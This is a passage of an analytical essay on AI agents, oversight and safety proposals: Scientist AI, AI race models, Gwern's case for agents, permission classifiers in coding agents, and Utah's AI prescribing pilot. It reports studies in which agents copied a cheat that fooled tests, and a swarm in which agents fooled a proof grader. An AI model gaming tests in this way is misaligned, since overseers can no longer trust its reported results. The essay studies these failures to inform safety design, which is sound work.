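The concession looks larger in 2026. Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and wrote one of the programs that checked it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a count in which 37.2% of conversations with one widely used assistant concerned computing and mathematical occupations, so most were about other things. The paper also describes agents that plan, use tools and act with little human direction as "ubiquitous in modern work".

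Drexler was right that companies would supply AI as services, and that AI could speed up its own development without a self-rewriting agent. He was wrong about the components companies would build those services from, and his safety argument depended heavily on those components. He expected training for a task to concentrate a system's abilities on that task. But Kimi K3.1 Pro became far better at hacking during training that nobody had designed to teach it hacking. The model behind a bounded service today can usually do much more than the service requires. Its limits are mostly the time, budget and permissions that an operator sets for each job and can change in a moment.

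### Agents that copy a cheat

Vaid's study is relevant to Drexler's hope that many systems would check one another. It consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session that submitted work as one agent. The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass it. An agent that couldn't complete the task honestly was free to stop and explain why.

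Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's last submission and whether the tests had accepted it. When the file contained only honest work, 4% cheated. When it contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too.

Other models varied widely. In another experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may differ in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

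The experiment closest to Drexler's proposal added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the file, where other agents could see a method that passed the test. Fifty-nine of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always with a rejection beside it, still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work would help.

Warnings from honest agents worked best early. When the file didn't show whether the tests had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the file showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

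A check also has to lead to action. The technology site tbreak describes a DeepMind study from September 2026 in which a swarm of agents worked on proofs. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader spread through a shared library and helped the swarm clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fake proofs, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

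These results don't refute Drexler's proposal. The agents in Vaid's experiments were mostly copies of one model, doing the same job and reading the same file. Drexler wants diverse systems with different tasks, and a translation system that never sees another system's work has nothing to copy. One finding supports his preference for short, separate jobs. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty file.

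The study is stronger evidence against the idea that using many systems automatically provides many independent checks. If most of the workers and reviewers are built on a few general models, the reviewers may share the workers' weaknesses. A developer who wants independent checks has to choose different models, control what information each one receives and give the reviewer the power to remove bad work.

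### Scientist AI

Karnofsky thought software normally had no goals, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks developers now have to build such software deliberately. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Companies generally train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers users approve of. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) warns that both stages can produce goals nobody asked for, because a model may pick up the aims of the people it imitates and may learn to pursue approval.

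*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's alternative and divides agency into three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence is the ability to learn and to reason from what one knows. A box limits affordances, and stunting mostly limits intelligence. Scientist AI would limit affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible.

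Its central part, the estimator, answers questions with probabilities, such as how likely a drug is to treat a lung disease or a spacecraft is to reach orbit. A second part, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to judge. The generator may produce misleading arguments, much as an untrusted AI may send a bad proof to Lean. Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, but the estimator is a trained network, so the safety of the whole design depends on keeping the estimator neutral.

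LawZero would first change the training data so that each claim comes with its source. For example, the estimator would learn as a fact that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat, and would have to estimate separately whether the Earth is flat. A thousand more such posts would teach it about the people who write them without raising the probability it assigns to the Earth being flat.

The training would also ignore what happens in the world as a result of an answer, a property Fornasiere and colleagues call consequence invariance. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning. An estimator that never receives feedback about outcomes is not trained to steer events.

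Self-fulfilling forecasts remain a problem, as they were for oracles. For example, a bank might fail because a trusted forecaster predicted its failure. LawZero borrows from the work on counterfactual oracles and would ask only conditional questions in training, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the estimator answers 90%, and how likely if it answers 1%. Each question can have an accurate answer, and the estimator doesn't determine which of the two futures occurs. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these answers also apply when people read them. They are hard to score, however, because the bank's customers can react to only one published forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem.

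The main proposed use is as a guardrail for other AIs. Before an agent runs a program or sends a message, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks it if that probability is too high. The agent can have goals, as long as the guardrail does not. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and the guardrail would have to understand plans at least as subtle as the agent's. If it could, it would partly address the problem Yudkowsky raised, that people cannot evaluate some of an AI's plans.

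Misuse could also turn a predictor into an agent, if someone repeatedly asks it what an expert would do next and then does it. LawZero therefore wants to stop the public from asking how agents would behave, and to have another copy of the system filter out harmful questions.

So far LawZero has published a design and a mathematical argument for it. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales still to come. The formal safety case, published in July, argues that a dangerous estimator would have to give coordinated false answers to many questions, and that training creates no incentive to do this and penalises the resulting inaccuracy. Under the stated assumptions, the chance of producing such a system by accident is extremely small. LawZero proposed experiments to test those assumptions, and in November Be Giant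 still described the system as one researchers were building.

The safety case covers only the risk that the predictor has hidden goals, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. LawZero is already researching such agents.

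## Why developers build agents anyway

LawZero is not the only developer working on agents. Developers face two separate pressures to build them. Precautions take time, so a developer who skips them can overtake one who doesn't. Agents are also more useful to users than systems that only give advice, so even a developer with no rivals would have a reason to build one.

### The race to be first

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in their 2012 paper on oracles that if the first very capable AI will give its owners a large advantage, every team has a reason to hurry. Building a box, testing it and restricting the questions all take time, so the winner is likely to be one of the less careful teams.

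A year later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

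Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain εse/µ. Against this, it wins one race in n anyway, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

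s = µ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. When µ is 1, a team can make up for even the largest gap in ability by dropping all its precautions. In that case, two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 settle at a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity is 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

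When the two hostile teams in the race know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts precautions to stay ahead.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single finish line and its teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, which no real developer knows. The more useful lesson is that teams in the model cut precautions only when doing so gains them time, so they would keep a safety measure that didn't slow them down.

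The model also includes only the winner's precautions. If four laboratories keep their AIs in perfect boxes and a fifth leaves its AI unboxed, the four boxes do nothing to restrain the fifth AI. A boxed AI could help only indirectly, for instance by designing defences that its owners finish building in time.

### What users gain from an agent

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that restricted systems would lose out to agents even if nobody were racing. The first half of the argument is economic. When one step in a process is much slower than the rest, speeding up the other steps barely speeds up the whole. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading program's decisions, making the program infinitely fast would only double the overall speed.

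Suppose an AI can do a job in 20 minutes, but the job has 200 steps and a person takes two minutes to approve each one. Approval adds 400 minutes, so the job takes seven hours. With an AI ten times as fast, it would still take 402 minutes. Without approval, the first AI would finish in 20 minutes and the faster one in 2. Removing the person makes the job 21 times as fast with the first AI and 201 times as fast with the second, so the owner gains more from doing so as the AI improves.

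The person may also make the results worse. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computers' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern adds that people usually want a result from an AI, and advice is a substitute. A traveller, for example, wants to arrive, and directions are only a means. Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, may not be purely a tool. Google has a commercial interest in traffic and advertising revenue, probably tests changes on its users all the time, and collects data from roads where its own directions have changed the traffic.

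The second half of Gwern's argument is about intelligence. A system that chooses what to learn from can learn faster than one that takes whatever data it receives. Suppose a system has to find the melting point of a new alloy, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it measures at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand measurements to find the melting point to within about one degree. If it chooses each temperature itself and always tests the middle of the remaining range, it needs only ten. Similarly, an agent may request cat photos when nearly all its photos are of dogs, or spend more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

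Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer, so it can match a tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act, and it doesn't account for the harm the agent's mistakes could cause.

The economic half of the argument is stronger. Many of the "actions" in the second half happen inside the computer, such as deciding which words of a sentence to focus on. A boxed system can do that, and AlphaGo needed no link to the outside world to play itself. Confinement makes an AI less intelligent mainly where it would learn most from live experiments, as it might in chemistry or running a business.

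### The forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes the second half in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no plans of its own. Barak thinks a language model can add to intelligence in the same way. Most of its ability comes from learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge, fixed collection. He estimates that this stage used 99.9% of the computation for training a chatbot of the GPT-3.5 generation. The remaining training is a light "adapter" that turns the predictor into something people can use.

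Barak thinks prediction dominates because a model can take trillions of small learning steps on stored text, and could never take that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He therefore expects tools and agents to specialise instead of competing, with many agents drawing most of their intelligence from a shared predictor. He doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop.

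Barak's account of where the ability came from described 2023 well. Reinforcement learning has mattered more since then, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained part of its hacking skill that way. His argument gives little reason to hope that developers will stop at tools. If the predictor holds nearly all the intelligence and the adapter takes few resources to build, anyone who has the predictor can make an agent. A commenter on the post made this point and added that competition would push people to do it.

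### From chatbots to agents

The chatbots of the early 2020s were much like Karnofsky's tools, in that they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. By 2026 the leading companies were training their models to carry out long tasks and selling them as agents. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which is marketing material, describes agents as infrastructure that businesses already use in production. Anthropic also found that on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

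The move to agents started in software. Early in 2026 agents were still rare in other work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The article also reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving any steps in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

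In the middle of the year, users still commonly approved agents' actions by hand. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they relied heavily on frequent permission requests to the user. In August, however, Claude Code began to drop step-by-step approval as the default. A second AI, a classifier, now checks each action and blocks the risky ones.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Users had been approving 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove people weren't reading. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection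 rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer guarding a company's live database would probably do better, and Anthropic still advises people to review such changes themselves. But independent studies have also found problems with human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Some requests also gave users very little information. For example, someone who approves a command to run a setup script approves whatever code the script contains. Developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*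 (2026) mostly found supervision demanding, even when agents had reduced their workload. The strain may also lead developers to approve code they don't fully understand, though this is only a hypothesis in the study.

So the record supports Gwern on the economics, at least for software. It also weakens Karnofsky's case for tools, which depended on a person examining each plan before it was carried out. But people do examine some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans presented for their approval, compared with 3% of requests about single actions. Asking users to approve a few plans may therefore protect them better than asking them to approve hundreds of steps, and it takes much less time.

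### An AI that prescribes

In medicine, the law normally requires a person's approval, so removing that requirement has to happen in public. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) instead reports that two physicians approve each prescription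 in the first stage and that a 10% sample is reviewed every month in the last.

In the first stage, the system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it recommends a treatment and a physician decides. In the second stage, the same software acts on its own recommendation. To move on, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of treating the first 100 without seriously harming any of them.

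The range of treatments stays fixed throughout. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the AI can select only from preapproved options and cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. Since acne creams are fairly safe, this limit probably protects patients more than the reviews do. It also costs the company almost nothing per patient, whereas a physician's approval takes time and money on every case, which may be why the approval requirement is loosened first. Similarly, Claude Code's classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even though most other actions no longer need a person's approval.

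Commercial pressure can still lengthen a fixed list, because a longer list would bring in more customers. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser said that he hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Utah's rules have already varied between pilots. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI in an earlier pilot renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions but "will not issue new prescriptions". The October pilot allows another company's AI to issue new prescriptions, though for milder drugs.

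### Rules and agreements

If competition rewards whoever drops a limit first, developers could all agree to keep it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and agreeing on precautions. But in their model a promise isn't enough, because teams have a reason to cheat unless they can check on each other. Suppose the two hostile teams from the earlier example agree on complete safety. A team that secretly lowers its safety by 1 percentage point gains about 1 point of expected value from its better chance of winning and loses only half a point from the added risk.

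In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on AI that governments could check. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and to encourage tools that lack at least one of the three. Governments would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove carelessness. Inspectors would look for breaches by tracking computing power, which is feasible because advanced AI depends on specialised chips from very few manufacturers.

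The strongest objection to a cap on computing power is that computing power is a poor measure of autonomy. Better algorithms let developers do more under the same cap, and a model below the cap can still be an agent. In Claude Code, a user can switch from approving each step to approving none with a keyboard shortcut, and counting chips would not reveal that change. Liability addresses autonomy directly, but it applies only after the harm, and a company that expects to win a race may accept the risk.

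Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a much lower limit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An international treaty would forbid anyone from holding more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 unless inspectors could monitor it. This would leave developers far less room to get around the rule with better algorithms. But small clusters are easier to hide than large data centers, so enforcement would be more intrusive, and the major powers would all have to accept the treaty before a disaster had convinced them it was needed.

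A government can also regulate what an agent does, regardless of how its makers trained it. In Utah's pilots, the state grants each company a temporary, conditional exception to the law against practising medicine without a licence. Officials look for breaches in monthly reports that the company writes itself. Such a rule covers only work that already needs a licence. State officials can also waive only state law, so it remains unclear whether Nolla's system also needs federal approval as a medical device.

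The officials who grant an exception may also want it to succeed. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and other drugs, and that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* recounts that the board urged the state's AI office to suspend the refill pilot and that the office declined. Board members did help design the acne pilot.
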